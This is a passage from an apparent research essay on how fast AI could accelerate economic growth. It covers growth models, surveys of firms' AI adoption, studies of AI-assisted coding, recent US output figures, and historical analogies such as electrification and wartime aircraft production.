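GATE's assumptions allow more growth than the earlier weak-link example, in which making 30 percent of tasks infinitely productive raised output by only 43 percent. That example used a σ of 0.5 and didn't let displaced workers move to other tasks. GATE lets workers move freely and has a slightly higher default σ, about 0.6. Under these assumptions, making 30 percent of tasks almost free could eventually raise output to about 2.5 times its original level. Most of the difference between the two results comes from letting workers move. If the increase took five years, growth would average 20 percent a year, and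 it would fall again unless AI took over more tasks.

Potlogea and Ho also tried less favourable assumptions. They supposed that investors get only part of the benefit of AI research, that there is an even chance AI will never be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks, and that displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and became explosive at around full automation.

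The default model also produces some results that are hard to believe. In it, the world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, and the economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho think that growth rate is extremely unlikely. They suggest several reasons why actual investment is so much lower, including expected regulation and the uncertain cost of robots, but they don't know which matters most. They think the low level of actual investment is some evidence that people invest too little in AI, but admit that investors might have noticed something the model leaves out.

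I put more weight on the second explanation. In GATE's default model, the planner knows how AI will develop and can invest for the benefit of everyone. A real company has to borrow money without knowing whether its next AI model will work, and a competitor may get the profits if it does. GATE is therefore more useful for showing how valuable automation could be than for predicting when anyone will pay for it.

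The economist Ben Golub, in a review for Epoch AI, praised the model for combining AI engineering with economic constraints such as the cost of adjusting investment. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that its results were hard to use because its settings were very different from what he considered likely. *On not feeling the AGI* objects that the model omits legal, regulatory and social obstacles, which are much of what we would want to know about in a slower transition.

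GATE also excludes the fastest scenarios. Potlogea and Ho say it can't represent a software intelligence explosion as people usually imagine one, because in the model software could improve that quickly only if the whole economy grew at rates such as 1,000 percent a year. The model also leaves out improvements in technology unrelated to AI.

### Research or ordinary work

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers, and ordinary work to remain the main source of AI's economic value even after that. In most accounts of an intelligence explosion, by contrast, AI automates research first and transforms the rest of the economy afterwards.

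Erdil and Barnett argue, in part, that research contributes less to growth than people think. US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. Research by private companies accounted for 0.2 percentage points of this, according to official estimates. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 points for public research, which brings research's share to about a fifth of the growth. Investment in more capital for each worker accounts for about half. US employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so there is far more to gain from automating labour in general than from automating research alone.

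A fifth probably understates research's contribution. Companies buy more equipment partly because research has made better equipment available, but these statistics count the purchase as a contribution from capital. Without better technology, investing in more of the same machines would eventually stop raising output per worker. Research accounts for about half of the growth that remains after subtracting capital's contribution, and that may be the fairer figure.

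A task's economic value today also doesn't determine how much automating it would accelerate growth. In Davidson and colleagues' condition, automating 1 percent of hardware research strengthens the feedback loops five times as much as automating 1 percent of production, although far more people work in production. A better chip design makes every later chip more productive, including those used to design new chips. Erdil and Barnett could therefore be right that most of AI's revenue will come from ordinary work, even if research determines whether growth accelerates.

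They also argue that research is hard to automate. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. The other tasks included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and planning long studies. They reason that an AI that could do all this could already do most other jobs.

That is a good argument about medicine, but a weaker one about AI research, which involves no toxic materials or tissue samples. For AI research, Erdil and Barnett point instead to the computing power needed for experiments. They cite an estimate that σ between labour and capital is 0.7 in US manufacturing, and calculate that a similar value in AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold. But they acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate for AI research. They also argued that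 research hadn't sped up dramatically after much of its programming was automated. METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast weakens this point, though a doubling is far from an explosion.

If they are right, people would have plenty of warning, because AI would disrupt ordinary jobs on a large scale before it transformed science. But we can't infer from this how soon that would happen. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expects AI to drive substantial economic growth in 30 to 35 years or more, while Barnett expects it in 10 to 15.

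### Narrow and broad capabilities

All these models become less reliable if AI's narrow ability to improve algorithms advances much faster than its broad ability to produce things people pay for. The software loop can accelerate even if only the narrow ability feeds back into AI research.

Whether broad capability accelerates too depends on how much of each improvement in algorithms carries over to it. Cunningham and colleagues show that it does if

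strength of the software loop + change in carry-over > 1

The second term is the percentage by which the carry-over rises or falls when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient. Suppose the software loop has a total strength of 1.2 and the second term is −0.3. Each tenfold gain in efficiency then makes algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast, but halves the amount that a given percentage improvement adds to broad capability. Broad capability therefore grows about 20 percent more slowly, even though AI research is accelerating.

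This could happen if larger training runs and better algorithms were enough to make AI superhuman at optimising code, but other work needed data that companies didn't have. An AI can find out within minutes whether a change made a program faster, but it may have to wait months to find out whether its advice to a company was good, and it might never learn what would have happened without it. Cunningham and colleagues consider it a strong simplification to divide work so cleanly, since progress on problems that are easy to check could eventually help with the rest.

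Narrow progress would also weaken the case for explosive growth across the economy. If AI did all software research but almost nothing in production, hardware or other research, the total in Davidson and colleagues' condition would stay close to 1, and the effect on GDP would be small.

Chip design could be an important exception. Engineers can use simulations to check many of a circuit's properties, such as speed and power use, before a factory makes it, so an AI that is good only at problems with checkable answers might still do much of the design work. If it did more than a fifth of hardware research and weak links didn't slow progress, chips could improve at an accelerating rate before AI was much use in most other jobs.

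## How fast AI reaches firms, factories and power grids

A better chip design raises output only after a factory has made the chip, a data centre has the power to run it and a customer has found a use for it. Customers' use of AI is the easiest of these to measure, because the US government has surveyed firms about AI every two weeks since 2023.

### How many firms use AI

The Census Bureau sends its survey to about 200,000 businesses at a time and asks whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services". The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that that wording left out simple tasks such as drafting emails, while the new question covers any business function.

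We can't join the two series because they come from different questions. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12 percent said yes to the old question in September 2025 and around 30 percent said yes to the new one by February 2026. Joining the series would make it look as if large firms had more than doubled their use of AI in five months.

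Each series shows steadier growth on its own. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI, as measured by the old question, rose by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. Under the new question, the share rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to the Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. It rose by 2.5 percentage points in the first 22 weeks and 4.8 in the next 24, so adoption seems to be speeding up, though the surveys are noisy and the share once fell by 1.4 points in two weeks. If the share kept rising by 4.8 points every 24 weeks, three-quarters of firms would use AI in about five years.

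After an executive order, the Census Bureau changed the question again in October 2026. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The first two results with this wording were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

Firms have also predicted their own adoption quite well. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, 22 percent of firms in the winter of 2025–26 expected to be using AI within six months. The share at the end of June was 21.7 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption also matched firms' plans in the first half of 2025. If AI were spreading explosively, we would expect adoption to keep exceeding those plans.

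Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of firms using it understates the share of people who work at one. The 18 percent of firms that used AI last winter employed about 32 percent of workers. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of these firms used AI in three or fewer business functions, and that two-thirds of users relied on it only to help people with tasks, not to take tasks over.

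Some surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of people who had taken the bank's small-business course, which found that 86 percent used AI but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their main operations. Estimates depend on who is surveyed and what counts as use, and Yotzov and colleagues note that published figures differ by more than a factor of ten.

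How long people use AI is more informative than whether they use it. The executives in their survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled what they got done in those hours, they would get about 4 percent more done in a 40-hour week.

### More agents, but no more firms reporting profits

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. Among respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent said their company was scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller companies, the share stayed at 22 percent.

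The share of respondents who credited AI with any effect on their company's operating profit, however, was 37 percent, about the same as in 2025. This measure is crude, because a company where AI's contribution grew from 1 to 4 percent of profit would give the same answer in both years. But the share reporting a significant effect of at least 5 percent was also flat, at about 6 percent.

Individuals were much more positive, and 80 percent said AI had made them more productive. They could be right even if their companies earn no more. A manager who writes a report in half the time may spend the time saved on something less valuable, and competition can force companies to pass the gains on to customers. Respondents may also overestimate how much AI helps them, as Anthropic's staff probably did.

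In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89 percent of executives said AI had not affected sales per employee at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. US executives expected 2.25 percent, or about three-quarters of a point a year. That would be a large improvement for a rich country, but far short of explosive growth. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, before most of this year's better agents came out, and they know more about their own firms than about where AI is heading.

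### Where the extra code goes

Programming is the best place to look for larger effects, because programmers adopted agents early and leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure was the number of pull requests, the sets of code changes that developers submit for review.

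The company reached that level in the tenth month, when developers submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Not all of that increase came from AI. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and accounted for other changes at the company by looking at developers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46 percent. Two stricter methods give only about 14 and 18 percent, and neither result is statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers think these methods wrongly attribute gains from growing AI use to the passage of time.

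Developers submitted about 12 percent more pull requests when they first started using AI, and about twice as many after nine months. They may have learned to use the tools better, or the models may have improved, and the study can't separate the two effects. The increase was much larger in code projects created since 2022 (44 percent) than in older ones (12 percent, which could be due to chance), so a bank that runs on decades-old software might gain less than this company did. The company also didn't limit what developers could spend on AI, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for a typical firm.

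As the amount of code grew, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviewers also left fewer comments on pull requests and approved more of them without comment. The company didn't have to undo changes more often than before, which is reassuring, but that measure doesn't capture damage that appears more slowly, such as code that nobody understands.

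Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further downstream. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. These are the increases for developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work on their own:

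| Stage | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

They then looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since the middle of 2025, but total use of new apps had not.

Some of this drop-off may be harmless. A release with twice as many features still counts as one release, and the study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be. People also have limited time for apps. But Demirer and colleagues found that a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience, so the extra supply doesn't seem to be mainly useful niche products.

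They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, even lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. We can put this estimate into the weak-link formula, treating writing code and getting it to users as two equally important stages. Making coding 2.8 times as productive then raises output by 24 percent. Making it infinitely productive raises output by 26 percent, so the 2.8-fold increase already provides almost all the possible benefit.

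But if the second stage then becomes twice as productive, output rises from 1.24 to about 2.3 times its original level. The low elasticity limits the gain from the first round of automation but makes the next round very valuable. He and colleagues show that a company can shift much of code review, one of the later stages, to AI within months. Testing, selling and persuading customers to change how they work may be harder.

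### Growth, productivity and jobs

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest pace in three years, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). That is about a seventh of the usual threshold for explosive growth. It is also only one quarter, and growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports growth of 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the last.

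AI contributed to US growth in the third quarter, but mostly because companies were building it. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that, according to the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and investment in software at 9.6 percent. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later finds a good use for it.

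If a US company buys $100 of foreign servers, investment and imports each rise by $100, and GDP stays the same because statisticians subtract imports. Only the American part of the project, such as the building and the wiring, adds to GDP. The 37.4 percent figure therefore overstates AI's contribution.

Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) makes the opposite mistake, concluding that AI investment is holding the economy back because imports of AI equipment took an estimated 1.5 points or so off third-quarter growth. But GDP already includes most of that equipment as investment, so subtracting the imports only cancels it out. The same article mentions a more believable Oxford Economics forecast that AI investment would add 0.4 points to growth.

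AI may also have raised consumer spending through the stock market. Richer households drove much of the growth in spending, and their shares had gained value before a recent AI-led selloff. This kind of growth depends on investors' expectations of AI, so it can reverse without any change in the technology.

Productivity growth would be better evidence that firms are benefiting from AI. Output per hour in US business rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, as output grew by 3.7 percent and hours worked by 0.1 percent, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But it was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, slightly below the average growth of 2.2 percent a year since late 2019. The government published these numbers before it raised its estimate of GDP, so it will probably revise them upwards.

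The 2.2 percent average is clearly higher than the 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. But the faster growth started three years before ChatGPT, so AI agents can't explain most of it. AI could still be adding some growth that we can't detect, because nobody knows how fast productivity would have grown without AI.

Even a big gain in programming would be hard to spot in US GDP, because software is a small part of it. If 30 percent more releases meant 30 percent more software of the same value, the one-time increase in GDP would be 0.6 percent.

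The job figures show no broad replacement of workers either. Job openings rose to 7.5 million in September, while layoffs stayed at about 1.6 million. Last winter only 2 percent of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 6 percent of the owners using AI had cut staff because of it and 5 percent had added staff. McKinsey's respondents expect more cuts next year, but about twice as many predicted cuts last year as report them now.

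National totals could hide job losses among groups such as junior programmers, especially if firms stop hiring instead of dismissing people. In official figures, workers' share of output fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947, which fits with automation. The fall matches one of Nordhaus's signs of an approaching singularity, but it has other possible causes and is weak evidence without faster productivity growth.

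### Chips, electricity and money

At the third-quarter growth rate, yearly US investment in computers and related equipment would double in just over two years. This investment is one of the fastest-growing parts of the economy, but it is growing about half as fast as Binder's imagined robot economy, where everything doubles in about a year.

The building boom may already be holding back other construction. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, says that data centres squeezed out home building, which shrank at an annual rate of 3.3 percent. Wiseman blames high mortgage rates. Home building has fallen in six of the last seven quarters, so mortgage rates probably explain much of the decline, though Binder expected this kind of competition for construction workers.

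Electricity matters more as AI grows. Suppose AI data centres use 3 percent of a country's electricity and double their use every year, while total generation grows by 3 percent a year. After four years they would need about 43 percent of the total. Power companies could cope with the doubling at first, but if it continued, they would then have to nearly double the country's supply within a few years. In Binder's simulation, generation takes about four years to double even after AI can do all human work. More efficient chips would help only if companies didn't use the electricity saved to run more AI.

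A data centre needs processors, memory, cooling, transformers and a grid connection at the same time, so a shortage of any of them can leave the others idle. This makes announced projects a poor guide to how fast data centres will come online. A developer can also apply for grid connections at several sites and build at only one, so a long queue may exaggerate demand, and a cancelled project may have been a duplicate. Counting the data centres already running is more useful.

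Kommersant's analysts link the surge in imports partly to a 15 percent US tariff on polysilicon products, such as solar cells, due to start on 4 December. They say companies that need these products for data-centre power bought early. If so, some of the third quarter's purchases would otherwise have been made later, and a fall in imports this winter wouldn't necessarily mean that the boom was over.

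AI companies could run short of money before they run short of electricity. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on future computing power. After the selloff in AI shares, economists warned that business investment might slow as investors scrutinize AI companies' valuations. Because these companies depend heavily on investors, a loss of confidence could slow construction within months, even if the models kept improving.

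### Pauses and politics

AI companies can also slow down on purpose, but pausing work on one model does little to reduce total research if the chips can be used for something else. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, it used most of the freed computing power on other models, and the net loss was less than a tenth of what the restricted models had been using.

A complete pause in training would delay new models by at least the length of the pause. It would have much less effect on ordinary firms in the short run, because three-quarters of them don't use existing models. Those firms could use a six-month pause to catch up.

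Rules about using AI could slow the economy for longer. Cunningham and colleagues think political and regulatory limits could slow deployment substantially even if AI research can sustain its own acceleration. For example, if a law requires a person to approve every loan or prescription, approvals can go only as fast as people can review them. Local opposition to data centres slows the whole industry only when good sites with enough power become scarce, because a company that can't build in one town may be able to build in another.

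### Slow spread or an early stage

One reading is that AI is spreading as other technologies have, from large firms to small ones and from easy tasks to harder ones, with benefits arriving well after firms buy it. This fits most of the evidence: adoption in line with firms' plans, flat profits, average productivity growth, and extra code that mostly doesn't reach users. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this pattern. Even Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, which reports Sam Altman's claim that we are now in the singularity, cautions that an intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life.

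The other reading is that we are early on a much steeper curve, which shows up in AI companies' revenue before it shows up in official statistics. Customers pay for AI in the month they use it, but reorganising their work takes longer. Revenue can also grow very quickly from a small base. For example, hypothetical AI sales of $100 billion a year would be about 0.3 percent of US GDP, too little to notice. If they tripled every year, they would pass 8 percent of today's GDP within three years.

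The company that He and colleagues studied shows why AI revenue could be an early indicator but also a misleading one. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, all of which is revenue for an AI company. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold over the same months, so the company was spending more than ten times as much on Claude Code per pull request. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents already say that running costs limit how much AI they use.

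Spending can't keep growing like this for long without visible effects on output and jobs. If a developer costs $12,000 a month, $856 is a small extra expense, and even a modest gain pays for it. Another 20-fold increase would bring the bill to about $17,000, more than the developer costs. A company would pay that only if AI were replacing developers or producing far more that customers wanted. Otherwise, revenue growth will slow, as the first reading implies.

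Revenue from customers outside the technology industry is a more useful indicator than total revenue, because AI companies and their investors can't create it by spending on each other. The gap between code commits and software releases is also useful. If releases rise from 1.3 times the old level towards 2 times or more, firms are clearing the bottlenecks between committing code and releasing it.

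Comparing industries may be the best test of whether AI is starting to transform production across the economy. In the spring, about 40 percent of information businesses and 34 percent of finance businesses used AI, compared with around 14 percent in retail. If AI is having this effect, productivity growth should speed up first in information and finance, and their gap with retail should widen as use deepens. If productivity growth speeds up equally in all industries, AI is probably not the main cause.

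## What earlier economic transformations show about speed

The gains from AI so far are small, but we can't infer from that how large they will become. Steam power, electricity and computers also spread for decades before they raised productivity much. Other changes were much faster. Between 1939 and 1944, the United States increased its yearly production of military aircraft more than fortyfold. These cases help us judge how fast AI could transform the economy only if we know what set the pace in each.

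### The British Industrial Revolution

Britain's output per person grew by 0.13 percent a year from 1086 to 1700 and by 0.48 percent a year from 1700 to 1870, according to Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development* (2022). The later rate is nearly four times the earlier one, but it raises average income by only about a fifth over a working life of 40 years.

*Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) reviews newer research and finds that growth accelerated gradually, rather than in the sudden take-off that older histories describe. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2016) dates the start of sustained growth to the 1660s, about a century before the first cotton mills. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates that English productivity rose by 2 percent per decade between 1600 and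 1800, and by 5 percent per decade between 1810 and 1860, which is still only about half a percent a year.

Bouscasse and colleagues find that much of the acceleration in output came from the falling importance of land rather than from faster productivity growth. Farms needed land, and its supply was nearly fixed, so each extra farm worker added less output than the one before. Mills and workshops needed little land, so their output could grow along with the number of workers and machines.

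AI could loosen a similar limit, with human labour as the scarce input instead of land. The British case shows that loosening such a limit can speed up growth without a burst of invention. It also shows how slow the process can be when people have to move from farms to towns and investors have to build mines, mills and canals. Steam engines and coal mining reinforced each other, because the engines pumped water out of the mines and the coal ran more engines. But people had to dig the mines and build the engines by hand, and they had to think of every improvement themselves. AI agents could do some of that thinking, but they could not do the physical work of digging mines.

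People also cite this period because of what happened to wages. Economics Observatory, a British website on economic research, says that real wages fell significantly in the early part of the Industrial Revolution, and that productivity began to grow quickly only from about 1820. But newer estimates by Crafts, quoted by the American think tank ITIF (2020), show that wages rose by 12 percent between 1770 and 1820 while output per worker rose by 16 percent. On those figures, wages grew little in those 50 years mostly because output per worker grew little.

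Crafts adds in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* that workers' share of national income hardly changed. Their wages kept up with the prices of what they produced but not with the prices of what they bought. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the stagnation to rapid population growth, which pushed wages down. This makes the comparison with AI less comforting. Agents that can do people's jobs would be more like the growing population than the new machines, because they would add to the supply of labour, and they could do so far faster than births did.

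### Electricity and the redesigned factory

The economic historian Paul David (1990) used the history of electricity to explain why computers hadn't yet raised productivity. In 1899, nearly two decades after Thomas Edison opened his first power stations, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003), the motors' share of factory power didn't reach half until about 1919, and was close to 80 percent by 1929.

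Factory buildings were a major reason for the delay. In a steam-powered factory, a large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. When owners first bought electric motors, they usually kept the shafts and used each motor to turn one section of them. This "group drive" saved some energy but left the factory much as it was.

The larger gains came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could have a single storey and lighter walls. Owners could place machines in the order in which materials passed through them, and change one department without stopping the others. But these changes worked best in a new building, and old factories were still profitable, so replacing them rarely paid.

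Electricity was also expensive at first. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that its real price fell only 1.3 percent a year between 1892 and 1902, but 10 percent a year between 1912 and 1920. By then large regional power companies had replaced many small local plants. The First World War and new immigration laws had cut off cheap European labour, and industrial wages rose 50 to 70 percent relative to prices in a decade. Owners building new factories in the 1920s therefore had cheap power and a strong reason to save labour.

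Output per unit of labour and capital in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright find that growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, so comparing industries will show AI's effects only while some use it much more than others. Even in that decade, productivity in the private economy as a whole rose by 22 percent, or about 2 percent a year.

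David also points out that a cost-saving technology should have its largest effect on productivity growth after more than half of its potential users have adopted it. Suppose a new method halves costs and spreads along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If x is the share of production that uses it, average cost is 1 − x/2, and productivity growth is proportional to

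x(1 − x) / (1 − x/2)

Productivity grows fastest when x is about 59 percent, and only about a seventh as fast when x is 5 percent. A quarter of American firms use AI, mostly for a few tasks, so the largest gains could easily be ahead, but they might also never come. David warns that we can't infer from the history of the electric motor how large the gain from computers will eventually be or when it will arrive.

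Countries that electrified later did it faster. Britain set up a national electricity board only in 1926 and built most of its grid between 1929 and 1933, but by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Japan relied entirely on borrowed technology, and by 1930 its switch to electric power was more complete than America's. A country that borrows a developed technology can avoid some of the pioneer's mistakes, though Japanese spinning mills still went through a stage of group drive, in which one motor runs several machines.

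Many firms now use AI somewhat as factories used group drive. They give an agent one step of an existing process and leave the other steps unchanged, and work piles up wherever people still have to review it. The comparison is weaker for work done on computers, which firms can reorganize without rebuilding anything and with help from agents. It is stronger for hospitals, warehouses and power grids, whose owners, like the factory owners, have expensive equipment that still works.

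### Computers and the productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists called this the productivity paradox. David reports that American output per hour grew by 0.83 percent a year between 1988 and 1996, 2.25 percentage points below the average for 1950 to 1972.

They had three main explanations. One was that the statistics missed benefits such as being able to book a flight by telephone at midnight. Another was that computers were a small part of the economy and people expected too much of them. By one estimate that David cites, hardware and software together added about a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth between 1987 and 1993. David preferred the third, that firms needed decades to reorganise around computers, as they had around electric motors.

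According to David, computers provided 0.56 percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8 percent in 1990. So in the late 1980s, when the paradox became famous, computerisation had gone about as far in the economy as electrification had in factories around 1900. From 1979 to 1997, the computer share grew 26.4 percent a year, almost exactly as fast as the share of factory power from motors that drove individual tools and machines grew between 1899 and 1914. But part of the computer figure is an extrapolation, and David thinks such close matches are probably coincidences.

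Offices' use of personal computers is more informative. The machines made individual tasks easier without changing how the whole office worked. Many firms kept their old mainframes and used the new machines as terminals for them, so they paid for both. Employees often produced polished reports with charts, even when nobody needed them. Someone also had to maintain the equipment, keep backups and help colleagues when things broke.

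Productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor. It slowed again within about a decade, and between 2007 and 2019 it averaged only 1.5 percent a year. The delay supports the view that AI will take decades to change the economy. The episode also shows that a delayed boom can be modest and brief.

A computer could help with a task only after somebody wrote software for it and somebody else learned to use that software. An AI agent can use existing software and follow instructions written for people, so it may need much less of the adaptation that took up the 1980s. Whether it does depends on its reliability. If employees have to check everything an agent produces, firms will get the same mixture of more output and more supporting work as they did with computers.

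### How long technologies take to reach other countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention, and the median lag was 35 years.

They estimated when each country began to use a technology by comparing the shape of its growth in use with America's, because records often start after adoption. Use grows steeply soon after adoption and then more gently, so a country whose curve is still steep must have started late. This method dates the adoption of steamships to 1813 in the United States, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. About a third of their estimates were too imprecise or implausible to use.

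The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country shortened throughout the two centuries, by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later the technology was invented. The trend was nearly the same before and after 1950, so computers and globalisation didn't start it. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years.

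| Technology | Year of invention in the data | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The two-year lag for 4G is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. The data end in 2023, so no country could show a lag of more than 14 years, and countries that will adopt late are missing. Fink and colleagues also measure 4G by how many people live within reach of a network, which a phone company can change by upgrading its masts, whereas they measure electricity and computers by how much people use them.

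The measured lag also depends on which invention date is used. The study dates the electric car to a General Motors prototype from 1973, although people were driving electric cars before the First World War. AI's lag would look like solar power's if we dated AI from the first neural networks in the 1950s, and more like the internet's if we dated it from ChatGPT.

Solar power is an exception to the trend because it was too expensive for most uses for decades after Bell Labs made the first silicon cell. The technologies with short lags mostly run on networks and devices people already have. AI agents share this advantage, unlike robots. Fink and colleagues find that even after developing countries adopt a technology, they use it on average only about half as intensively as rich countries do.

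### Military aircraft in the Second World War

American factories made a little over 2,000 military aircraft in 1939 and about 96,000 in 1944. Yearly production doubled about every 11 months for five years, even though the average aircraft was getting larger.

The government bought almost everything the industry could make, so manufacturers could count on demand. It also paid for many of the factories and gave them priority for aluminium and machine tools. Manufacturers also started with designs that worked. Ford began building its Willow Run plant in 1941 to make the B-24 bomber, which another company had designed and first flown in 1939. Ford still didn't reach its goal of about one bomber an hour until 1944.

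Practice then made production cheaper. The engineer Theodore Wright had noticed in 1936 that the labour needed for each aircraft fell by about 20 percent whenever the total number ever built doubled. At that rate, an aircraft needs about a quarter of the original labour after six doublings.

The US economy as a whole grew 17 to 19 percent a year between 1941 and 1943, much more slowly than aircraft production. This is probably the best evidence we have of how fast a large, advanced economy can grow when its government puts production above all else. The rate is well below 30 percent, the usual threshold for explosive growth, and it was helped by slack that no longer exists: about one worker in seven was unemployed in 1940.

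At the wartime pace, production of humanoid robots could rise from roughly 17,000 a year to 10 million in about eight and a half years, compared with 28 years if it doubled every three years. But manufacturers don't yet have a robot that can do most physical jobs, so they have no equivalent of the B-24 to copy, and no single buyer has promised to take every robot they make.

Robots that build factories could also keep adding to the supply of workers, as in Binder's model. Bombers couldn't be used to make more bombers, so bomber production could grow only as long as the government could move workers and materials from other industries, and it fell by about half in 1945.

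### Growth by copying in South Korea and China

Income per person in Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan grew by about 6 percent a year between 1960 and 1995, according to Comin and Hobijn. At that rate, income rises almost eightfold in 35 years. Britain took 170 years to slightly more than double its income.

These economies could adopt technologies that others had already invented. Their adoption lags were often longer than those in sub-Saharan Africa for technologies invented before 1950, but about as short as in other rich countries for technologies invented since then. Japan had closed a similar gap earlier. Its income per person rose from 42 percent of the average for today's industrialised countries in 1870 to 126 percent in 1980.

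Economists disagree about how much of the growth came from better technology and how much from more machines, schooling and workers. For South Korea, their estimates of productivity growth are close, at 1.5 and 1.7 percent a year. Neither figure is unusual for a rich country, so most of South Korea's unusually fast growth came from investment and labour. Comin and Hobijn caution that the split depends on whether a modern machine is counted as better technology or as more capital.

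China did the same on a larger scale. Its economy grew by nearly 10 percent a year for three decades after the government began market reforms in 1978, so output doubled about every seven years. That is faster than the eight-year doubling Christiano expects for the whole world early in an AI takeoff. China's growth then slowed to about 5 percent as it had less left to copy and its workforce stopped growing.

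A frontier economy can't grow this way, because it has no more advanced economy to copy. This is a good reason not to expect American growth of 10 percent from better management or more investment alone. It is a weaker objection to fast growth from AI, for two reasons. First, South Korea's experience suggests that investment can produce most of the growth, and machines that replace workers would let a rich country invest heavily without running short of labour. Second, most firms aren't at the frontier. Once one insurer has worked out how to run its claims department with agents, others can copy it, as Japanese factories copied unit drive.

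### Kremer's model of population and ideas

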